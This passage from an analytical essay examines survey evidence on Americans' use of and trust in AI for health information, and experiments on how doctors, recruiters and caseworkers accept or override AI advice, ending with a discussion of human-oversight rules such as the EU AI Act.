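Average trust in AI can fall among both users and non-users without anyone changing their mind, if the people who start using it trust it less than existing users do but more than the remaining non-users do. Something like this may be happening, because AI is attracting people who were slower to adopt it. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use for health grew most among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people aged 60 and over who use AI in their personal lives rose from 36 percent in April 2025 to 50 percent in November.

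Young adults are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for health, but they are also more likely to expect AI to worsen patients' health. In Pew's June survey, 44 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17 percent of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 45 percent expected AI to worsen patients' health, compared with 26 percent of the older group. The younger group's figure was 29 percent in 2022.

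Other comparisons in the same survey point the opposite way. Among people more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, 60 percent used chatbots for health, compared with 21 percent of those more concerned than excited. Young people's greater use of chatbots probably has causes unrelated to their view of AI in medicine, such as familiarity with the technology or difficulty getting a doctor's appointment.

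### Before, after or instead of a visit

Most people who use AI for health also see professionals. In West Health and Gallup's survey, 59 percent of recent users said they used AI because they preferred to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56 percent because they preferred to do it afterwards, so at least 15 percent gave both reasons. Forty-six percent said AI had made them more confident about talking to a provider or asking questions.

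Pew's figures are consistent with this. In June 2026, 22 percent of all adults used chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor, and 15 percent used them to help decide whether to see one. The first group had already seen a professional, while the second may have included both people whom a chatbot reassured and people whom it sent to a doctor.

AI sometimes replaces a visit to a health care provider. In West Health and Gallup's survey, 84 percent of recent users of AI for health still saw a provider, but 14 percent said that information or advice from AI had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made. West Health projects this to roughly 14 million Americans, but 14 percent of the 66 million people it estimates have used AI for health is only about 9 million. Either number is only roughly 4 or 5 percent of American adults.

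In KFF's poll, 42 percent of people who had used AI for physical health and 58 percent of those who had used it for mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other provider. These figures seem to show far more replacement, but KFF did not ask whether these people would have seen anyone without AI. Many health questions never lead to an appointment. In the Gallup survey, for example, 59 percent of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise.

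The 14 percent is a better estimate of substitution, although it is self-reported and not causal evidence. The survey has no matching figure for visits that AI prompted. About 22 percent of users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and some may have seen a doctor as a result.

Polls that count how many people consult professionals can miss a fall in how often they do so. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of adults in KFF's poll had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about 85 percent in Pew's got it from providers at least sometimes. It infers that AI has not stopped people seeking professional care. The totals show that few people have abandoned professionals altogether, but a woman who saw her doctor four times last year and once this year would count towards the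 80 percent in both years.

*1 in 3 Americans Say AI Diagnosed a Health Problem*, a commercial poll by the health-testing website Testing.com, surveyed 1,000 adults in April 2026. One in six said they had stopped seeing a primary care doctor and now relied on AI and urgent care, and 30 percent said AI had identified a condition that their doctor had missed or dismissed.

Testing.com has an interest in people managing their own health, and it also promotes its poll's finding that a quarter of adults order lab tests for AI to analyse. The poll's one-in-six figure, about 17 percent, is several times the share of adults who West Health and Gallup found had skipped even a single visit. Everyone in the Testing.com poll had seen a provider within the past year, and urgent care clinics also employ professionals, so these respondents had not left professional care entirely.

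### People who had no visit to give up

Some people consult AI because they can't get or afford an appointment. Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 14 percent said they had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and 16 percent said they could not access a provider. Among those earning less than $24,000 a year, 32 percent said they had been unable to pay, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38 percent of users under 30 said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6 percent of users aged 50 and over.

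Asking a chatbot and not seeing a doctor is not evidence that trust has moved from doctors to AI. Suppose 100 people do this about a rash. Of these, 35 could not have afforded or obtained an appointment, and 50 would have waited for a mild rash to clear up anyway. Only the other 15 replaced a visit. If ten of them skipped it because the chatbot's answer satisfied them, and five because they had come to think less of doctors, trust in doctors fell in at most five of the 100 cases.

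People who could have paid but preferred not to are harder to classify. In the Gallup survey, 27 percent of recent users gave this as a reason. Some of them may have substituted AI for a professional without losing any trust in professionals. For example, a patient who would once have paid $150 to ask a doctor about a rash, because the only alternative was to worry about it, might not pay now that a chatbot will discuss it for free.

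Lack of access explains only part of AI's popularity. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, 48 percent of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28 percent of lower-income adults, even though cost matters more to poorer users. But Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, using KFF's data, reports that 40 percent of uninsured adults had sought health information from AI, compared with 31 percent of insured adults. Young adults are more likely both to lack insurance and to use AI, so age may account for some of that gap.

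All these polls are about health in the United States. The share of AI users who have no professional to leave could be larger in law and finance than in medicine, because someone with a tenancy dispute or a pension to invest may never have had a lawyer or financial adviser.

In the Gallup survey, 21 percent of recent users gave as a reason for using AI that they had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider, which is the reason closest to distrust. Some of them may have turned to AI because they had lost trust in that provider, in which case the provider's behaviour caused the loss, not the arrival of AI. The survey's published results don't show whether people like these also trust AI more.

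### Whether people who distrust others choose AI

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, argue that people who distrust others rely instead on AI, which seems more neutral or competent. They call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia, with an average age of 19, to choose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide in each of 30 situations. These included wanting to know when the light bulb was invented and deciding whether to take revenge on somebody.

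The students chose an adult 35 percent of the time, AI 28 percent and a peer 25 percent. They mostly preferred AI for factual questions and people for social or moral ones. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then trained statistical models to predict who would choose AI in three situations where it was the most common choice. The models used the students' background and how much they said they trusted each kind of guide. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

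The models predicted these choices poorly. One measure is the chance that a model ranks a random student who chose AI above a random student who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63. The paper emphasises another measure, average precision, on which they scored between 0.86 and 0.88. But its other results imply that about 80 percent of students chose AI in each of these situations, so even random predictions would have an average precision of about 0.8. Always predicting AI would have been right about 80 percent of the time, while the models were right 61 to 71 percent of the time.

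A fourth model, with a score of 0.74, was better at identifying a group of students who chose AI relatively often. These students also tended to trust people less, but they chose AI in only 33 percent of situations, compared with 28 percent for the whole sample.

The choices also force a trade-off, because a student who thinks poorly of priests, peers and adults still has to pick someone, and may pick AI without trusting it more than other students do. *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), a later study of 102 students, used a slider that ran from complete preference for AI to complete preference for a human, which forces the same trade-off. None of the humans in the first study was a doctor, lawyer or other professional, so its results are weak evidence about whether people who distrust professionals trust AI more.

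Larger surveys in which respondents rated people and AI separately give little support to deferred trust. In the English figures from Everett and colleagues and the Chinese survey of AI users, people who trusted others more also tended to think better of AI. In the study by Landrum and colleagues, people sceptical of medical authority had a slightly higher opinion of the "AI nurse", but not of ChatGPT.

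### What a correlation can hide

Differences in how trusting people are can hide displacement. Suppose each person's trust in doctors and in AI depends on her general tendency to trust, g, and on how good her experiences with doctors have been, x. Her trust in AI also depends on other influences, e.

trust in doctors = g + x

trust in AI = g − 0.5x + e

Displacement is real in this example, because when better experiences raise a patient's trust in her doctor by one point, her trust in AI falls by half a point. Let g and x each have a variance of 1 and e a variance of 0.75, with all three unrelated. Both kinds of trust then have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the correlation is 0.5 ÷ 2, or +0.25. A pollster would see that people who trust doctors more also trust AI more, and could easily conclude there was no displacement.

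Age can create the opposite illusion, that trust in AI displaces trust in doctors. Suppose younger people rate both doctors and AI at 4.5 out of 7 on average, while older people rate doctors at 5.5 and AI at 3.5. Within each age group, the two ratings are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. If the sample is half young and half old, the overall correlation is −0.2, but only because the two generations differ on both questions.

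Access to care could have a similar effect. People without a regular doctor have had less chance to come to trust one, and they may have learned to value AI because they use it more. NORC reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. If those people also trust doctors less, trust in AI and trust in doctors would be negatively correlated even if using AI had not changed anyone's opinion of doctors. Comparing people of the same age with similar access to care would reduce both problems, but not the one caused by some people being more trusting in general.

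Surveying the same people over time would help separate changes in trust from differences in how trusting people are. Gallup and Pew both maintain standing panels, so they could ask members to rate doctors and AI separately and repeat the questions a year later. General trustingness probably changes little in a year, so it would be unlikely to explain the pattern if the people whose trust in AI grew most also tended to lose trust in doctors. The pollsters would still need to ask whether a chatbot had caught a doctor's mistake in the meantime, since that alone could change both ratings.

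## How professionals weigh AI advice, and what this means for oversight

Pew's June 2026 poll found that many people will accept AI in health care as long as a professional checks its work. That check protects patients only if the professional can tell good AI advice from bad. Doctors and recruiters who review AI advice have to weigh it against their own judgement, and they can trust either too much.

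### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Suppose an AI and a recruiter each predict which of 100 job applicants would do well. The AI is right for 80 applicants and the recruiter for 70.

| | Recruiter right | Recruiter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 | 20 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 10 |

If the recruiter always accepts the AI's answer, the employer gets the same 80 correct decisions it would get without her, but has also paid for her review. If she always keeps her own answer, the employer gets 70 and the AI's advice is wasted. The two disagree about 30 applicants, and she is right about 10 of them and the AI about 20. If she overrode the AI only in those 10 cases, the employer would get 90 correct decisions.

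No real recruiter would sort the disagreements perfectly. Let a be the share of those 10 cases in which she overrides the AI, and b the share of the 20. The number of correct decisions is then

80 + 10a − 20b

In this example, the professional is right in 10 of the 30 disagreements and the AI in 20, so her review helps only if her override rate when the AI is wrong is more than twice her rate when it is right. If she overrides it in 8 of the 10 cases and 2 of the 20, she gets 86 right, compared with 80 for the AI alone. If she overrides it in half of all disagreements, whoever is right, she gets 75.

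The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its decisions. If the AI is right about 92 applicants, the recruiter might be right in 4 of the cases where they disagree and wrong in 26. To correct more errors than she introduces, she would then have to be more than 6.5 times as likely to override the AI when she is right as when she is wrong.

### Doctors and managers who discount the AI

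In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested whether doctors give AI advice the weight its accuracy deserves. They showed 372 Danish primary care physicians six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. For some, the result came from a urine dipstick, a cheap test they use routinely, and for others from a hypothetical AI tool that used both the dipstick and the patient's medical history.

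The researchers gave both tests the same accuracy, with positive results for 80 percent of infected patients and 40 percent of uninfected ones, so the physicians should have responded to both equally. But they changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 7.6 points (41 percent) less after an AI result.

Much of the difference came from physicians who ignored the AI almost completely. About 34 percent of those with the AI tool changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7 percent of those with the dipstick. The rest responded to a positive AI result about as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but they still gave too little weight to a negative AI result.

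By Bayes' rule, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative result divides them by three. The table applies both this rule and the physicians' average responses to a patient with a 50 percent chance of infection before the result.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians using the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians using the AI | 65% | 35% |

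Medical training teaches doctors that this kind of dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than confirming one. They had no such rule of thumb for the AI, and they did not draw the same conclusion from its accuracy figures alone. The mistake also affected treatment. Doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative result from the AI than after one from the dipstick.

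In another part of the experiment, physicians saw the AI and dipstick results together. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which made the dipstick largely redundant. They should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than physicians who thought the two results were independent, but they changed them by almost the same amount. Doctors can therefore give too little weight to an AI result on its own and still count the same evidence twice when that result agrees with another test.

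Physicians who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that used video and email consultations less, but their prescribing was no worse. Many of their comments expressed general scepticism, such as "I don't trust AI yet", even though the researchers had asked physicians to assume that the tool was clinically approved. Such doubts might be reasonable for a real product, since a doctor knows the dipstick from experience but has only the developer's claims about the AI's accuracy.

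None of the physicians mentioned legal liability. Huang and colleagues point out that malpractice lawsuits are very rare in Denmark, so liability could still matter elsewhere. Irlenbusch cites work by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers resisted algorithms more because they felt more accountable for the consequences of following bad advice.

Managers may resist AI because they overrate their own judgment. In the experiments reported in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler), participants playing managers could choose workers themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm. They were overconfident on average. Feedback on their own hiring performance made them more willing to use the algorithm, but an explanation of how it worked did not. A manager who thinks she is right 90 percent of the time has little reason to defer to an algorithm that is right 80 percent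 of the time, even if she understands how it works.

Real hiring records show a similar problem. Human Resources Online's *When algorithms outdo recruiters in hiring success rates* describes a study of more than 300,000 hires at 15 companies, mostly for jobs such as data entry. An algorithm recommended candidates based on a job test, and managers could overrule it. The people they hired against its recommendation tended to leave sooner. These hires also did no better on another measure of performance, according to Carrier Management (2015), which matters because the managers might have been looking for something other than loyalty. The study predates modern AI, so it is better evidence about managers than about current hiring tools.

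### Fear of being seen to follow AI

People may also reject good advice because they worry that accepting it will look bad. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images. The freelancers answered each question, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist reviewed their results to help decide which 30 percent would get a second job at double the pay.

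The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers who knew their switches were visible changed their answers in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent in the other group, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent. They lost about six correct answers for every ten switches they avoided.

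Workers should have gained nothing by hiding their reliance on AI, because they knew the specialist had instructions to judge only who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. They hid it anyway, even when told that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform.

Almog then let workers choose which quality the company would praise in public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They seem to have been right to fear a penalty. When returning workers rated one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

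Doctors may face similar pressure, although categorising images is far from practising medicine. Almog cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. If a hospital recorded how often its doctors disagreed with an AI, some might therefore disagree just to appear skilled.

Scrutiny can also lead professionals to rely more on AI. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, discuss a study by Albright in which judges setting bail followed an algorithm's recommendations partly because doing so protected them from blame if a defendant reoffended. Making professionals more accountable for their decisions can thus lead them to rely on AI too little or too much, depending on whether their colleagues and superiors are more likely to punish them for following its advice or for rejecting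 it.

### Following advice that is wrong

A doctor who starts by trusting an AI can remain mistaken despite seeing contrary evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians recruited online to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered.

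The labels were wrong about patients' sensitivity to the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians in the final sample, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. Yet the physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled as highly sensitive, and afterwards judged it more effective for them. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice, as DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) also describes.

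Following the labels can make them look correct. Suppose a physician in the first experiment treats 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 15 of the other 30. On average, 65 percent of the first group will recover and 45 percent of the second. The first group does better only because the physician treated more of its patients. To discover this, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recover at the same rate.

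These experiments do not show that doctors defer to AI in particular, because no group received the same labels from a human expert. Members of the public had made the same mistake in an earlier study that did not attribute the labels to AI. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more when deciding whom to treat. The mistake may instead occur because people find it hard to abandon any classification once they have begun acting on it. In practice, doctors would also know far more about their patients than a single label.

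Clinicians may also accept advice that they suspect is wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. The clinicians accepted 50 percent of the incorrect recommendations and rejected 16 percent of the correct ones. They trusted the incorrect recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so they had noticed some difference in quality but often did not act on it.

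The reviewers still made the right choice in 66 percent of cases, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right in only 48 percent, because the researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. A useful AI would be right much more often, and the same reviewers could then introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and reviewers reject half of its wrong answers and 16 percent of its correct ones. They will reject about 2.5 wrong answers and 15 correct ones. If they then find the correct answer 80 percent of the time, they will fix two errors and introduce three.

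This calculation is only an illustration, because reviewers would probably reject fewer answers from an AI that was rarely wrong. The study was also a small pilot that did not verify the participants' credentials, and nurses do not usually make diagnoses alone. Its clearest lesson is that a reviewer's stated doubts are a poor measure of how well the review works.

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports a similar gap between trust and behaviour among recruiters. The 694 French professionals in the experiment said they trusted a human expert's recommendation more than an algorithm's. But when the algorithm recommended the less suitable of two candidates, they favoured that candidate.

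Better AI could make reviewers less careful. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, especially if they were experienced. The result suggests that reviewers need a reason to keep paying attention, and an AI that is right 99 times in a row gives them very little reason to.

### When the AI's reasoning crowds out private knowledge

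A reviewer is most useful when she knows something the AI does not. For example, a recruiter may have noticed that an applicant was rude to the receptionist. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after an AI explains its recommendation.

The researchers recruited 752 people online to play hiring managers. Each applicant had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined whether hiring the applicant was correct. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 applicants without seeing personality scores and 20 more with them. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never saw the personality scores, and the researchers told participants so. For each applicant, participants made an initial decision,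 saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some also saw the AI's reasoning, in a short or long version.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI when participants knew personality fit | Gain in accuracy from knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group became more accurate when they could see the personality scores, but those who also saw the AI's reasoning gained less. They agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew it lacked the most important information. The AI's reasoning about education and experience could be sensible and still be a bad guide to whom to hire.

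Participants who saw the reasoning did slightly better before they had the personality scores, because they followed an AI that was more accurate than they were. This left them less room to improve, so their smaller gain does not mean that reasoning made their final decisions worse by the same amount. The increase in agreement once participants had the scores is more direct evidence that reasoning reduced their use of the scores.

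The participants were not professional recruiters, and the task was artificial. Experts might be more confident in what they know, but they might also find an explanation in their own field's jargon more persuasive. A doctor faces a similar choice when an AI fluently explains blood results without having been told that the patient looks much sicker than last week.

One proposed safeguard is for doctors to commit to a first opinion before seeing the AI's. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that this might reduce over-reliance, and patients in the German eye-clinic experiments preferred it. But Chen, Gao and Liang's participants all made a decision before seeing the AI's advice, and its reasoning still moved them towards its answer. Asking reviewers to write down what they know that the AI does not might work better, since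 they risk neglecting that information, but their experiment did not test this.

### Caseworkers and algorithms

Employment offices have years of records on what happens when professionals can overrule an algorithm. In Sweden, an algorithm predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work and recommends support programmes for those with the poorest prospects. A caseworker then decides whether the jobseeker joins a programme or searches alone. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, estimated what would have happened if caseworkers had followed the algorithm every time, using the fact that the booking system assigns them to jobseekers more or less at random.

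Caseworkers have a good reason not to follow an algorithm's predictions blindly, because the people who most need help do not always benefit most from it. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20 percent chance of finding work alone and 22 percent with a programme, while another has a 50 percent chance alone and 60 percent with a programme. An office that gives its only place to the person in greatest need will choose the first, while one that wants to raise employment will choose the second. An algorithm that predicts only who will find work alone cannot identify who would gain more from the programme, even if its predictions are perfect.

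The caseworkers' changes did not serve either aim. Among the people they left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, so the caseworkers were not better at identifying who needed help. Only 20 percent of them did better than the algorithm. Overall employment was also lower among jobseekers whose caseworkers deviated more from the algorithm.

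Poor prediction may not be the only cause. When caseworkers withheld a programme from jobseekers they expected to find work soon, those jobseekers did find work more often than randomly chosen ones would have. Rambjer takes this as evidence that caseworkers also had other aims. That is plausible, but doing better than chance is a low standard, and the algorithm might have predicted better than the caseworkers did.

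One of those aims may have been fairness. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects of finding work justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this by giving more places to people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among Swedish-born jobseekers and did not change among immigrants. Human reviewers can therefore spot and correct a real bias in an algorithm without raising employment in either group.

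An algorithm can also change how professionals behave towards clients without recommending anything. Arni and Körtner studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases. The aim was to direct more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment.

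Caseworkers instead were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month when the algorithm predicted a short period of unemployment, and those jobseekers found work faster as a result. When caseworkers had only their own expectations to go on, they did not give extra attention to people they expected to be unemployed only briefly, so they were probably not just favouring easy cases.

Arni and Körtner argue that the prediction changed whom supervisors would blame. A supervisor may put a jobseeker's year of unemployment down to a difficult case, but it looks like the caseworker's failure if an algorithm had predicted two months. Caseworkers could protect themselves by spending more time on people with good predictions. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, whereas Almog's experiment varied whether reliance on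 AI was visible. Caseworkers also changed only one of the four practices the researchers measured.

The predictions were hardly worth following, since they explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own guesses. So a professional can respond to a poor algorithm because of what her boss might learn from it, even if she has little faith in it.

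### Taking the reviewer out

If professionals often ignore good advice, the AI may do better without them. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did so in a trial of teacher screening in Ghana by Awuah and colleagues. Some applications went to human evaluators alone, some to evaluators with AI assistance, and some to the AI alone. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*, assisted evaluators saw either the AI's scores alone or the scores with an explanation.

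Fully automated screening raised the success rate in later stages of hiring by 11 percentage points, or 73 percent, compared with human screening, which implies an increase from about 15 to 26 percent. Giving human evaluators AI assistance brought no improvement, because they thought the AI could not distinguish good applicants from bad ones. In the earlier example, this corresponds to an employer who could have had the AI's 80 correct answers but got the recruiter's 70.

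The result applies to one stage of one organisation's hiring, where the AI was better than the evaluators. An automated screener can also have faults that don't show in a single application. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models, independent of candidate quality* is a 2026 audit that used AI-written cover letters. An evaluator reading one letter at a time would be unlikely to notice such a pattern, but an auditor comparing scores for hundreds of letters could find it without reviewing every decision.

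Another option is to give the AI and the professional different tasks, as Jabarian and Henkel did in the Philippines. Human recruiters made slightly more job offers to applicants the AI interviewed, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The recruiters could use what applicants told the AI without having to decide whether to trust its judgment.

### Rules that require a human

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the same article, overseers should be able to disregard an AI's output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Vinas and colleagues describe the Act as expecting human overseers in fields such as healthcare to validate or reject what an AI produces.

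An overseer can have the authority and information to reject bad AI advice and still fail to do so, and being aware of the problem may not prevent this. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study trusted the wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them. The participants who overlooked their private knowledge knew exactly what information the AI lacked.

Under a more specific rule at Sweden's employment service, a caseworker makes every decision and must record a reason for departing from a recommended programme. Caseworkers overruled the algorithm often enough to make outcomes worse, even though accepting a recommendation takes less effort, which could encourage them to approve it without thinking. The rule's main benefit may be the record it creates, which lets researchers or managers check which reasons for overriding the algorithm tend to be good.

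The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, relies more on appeals. Where it allows a fully automated decision with serious consequences, it generally gives the person affected a right to human intervention and to contest the result. This directs the reviewer's time to disputed cases, in which the client may supply facts that the AI did not have. Appeals do little for people who never realise that something went wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews and may mark down non-native English speakers because poor audio leads to a bad transcript. A rejected applicant would probably not know that she had grounds for appeal, and a reviewer could not tell from her score alone but might by listening to the recording.

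A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in early 2025 would allow AI systems to prescribe medicines autonomously, according to The Conversation's *AI’s Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (2025). GPT-4's success in screening teachers in the Ghanaian experiment is weak support for such a bill, because it reveals little about how safely an AI would prescribe, and a bad prescription can kill a patient. The experiments with physicians show that doctors can miss an AI's errors, but not how many errors would reach patients if no doctor checked the prescriptions.

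The best argument for requiring a professional to review AI advice is that she may know things the AI does not. A doctor can examine a patient, and a caseworker may learn that a jobseeker has just lost her childcare. Irlenbusch describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which people improved loan decisions by correcting an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question its advice. The argument is much weaker when the reviewer sees only what the AI has seen and has too little time to look for more.

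Liability is a separate argument for human oversight. A patient harmed by bad advice needs someone to hold responsible, which is easier with a licensed doctor than with a chatbot. But being responsible does not make the doctor better at spotting errors. If she takes all the blame for following a wrong recommendation and none for rejecting a right one, she has a reason to override the AI too often. If following the AI protects her from blame, she has a reason to defer to it. The law could avoid both problems by judging whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew, or by making the hospital or developer share the cost of mistakes.

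People may also value a human decision for its own sake. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which about two thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. A right to speak to a person could therefore keep some applicants from withdrawing, even if the person rarely changed the result. Being heard benefits applicants, but an employer should not present it as evidence that the decisions are more accurate.

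The case against mandatory review is that it can cost money, weaken good AI advice and give clients false reassurance. A patient may take a chatbot's recommendation more seriously because a doctor has approved it. But if the doctor approves nearly everything, her approval is little evidence that the recommendation is good.

Regulators could require organisations to test whether human review of AI advice works. A hospital could mix past cases with known outcomes into a doctor's normal workload, including some where the AI was wrong. It could then count how often she corrected the AI's errors and how often she rejected its good advice. If the doctor and AI together did no better than the AI alone, the hospital could give her more time or information, have her review only certain kinds of cases, or move her to work where her judgement makes more difference.
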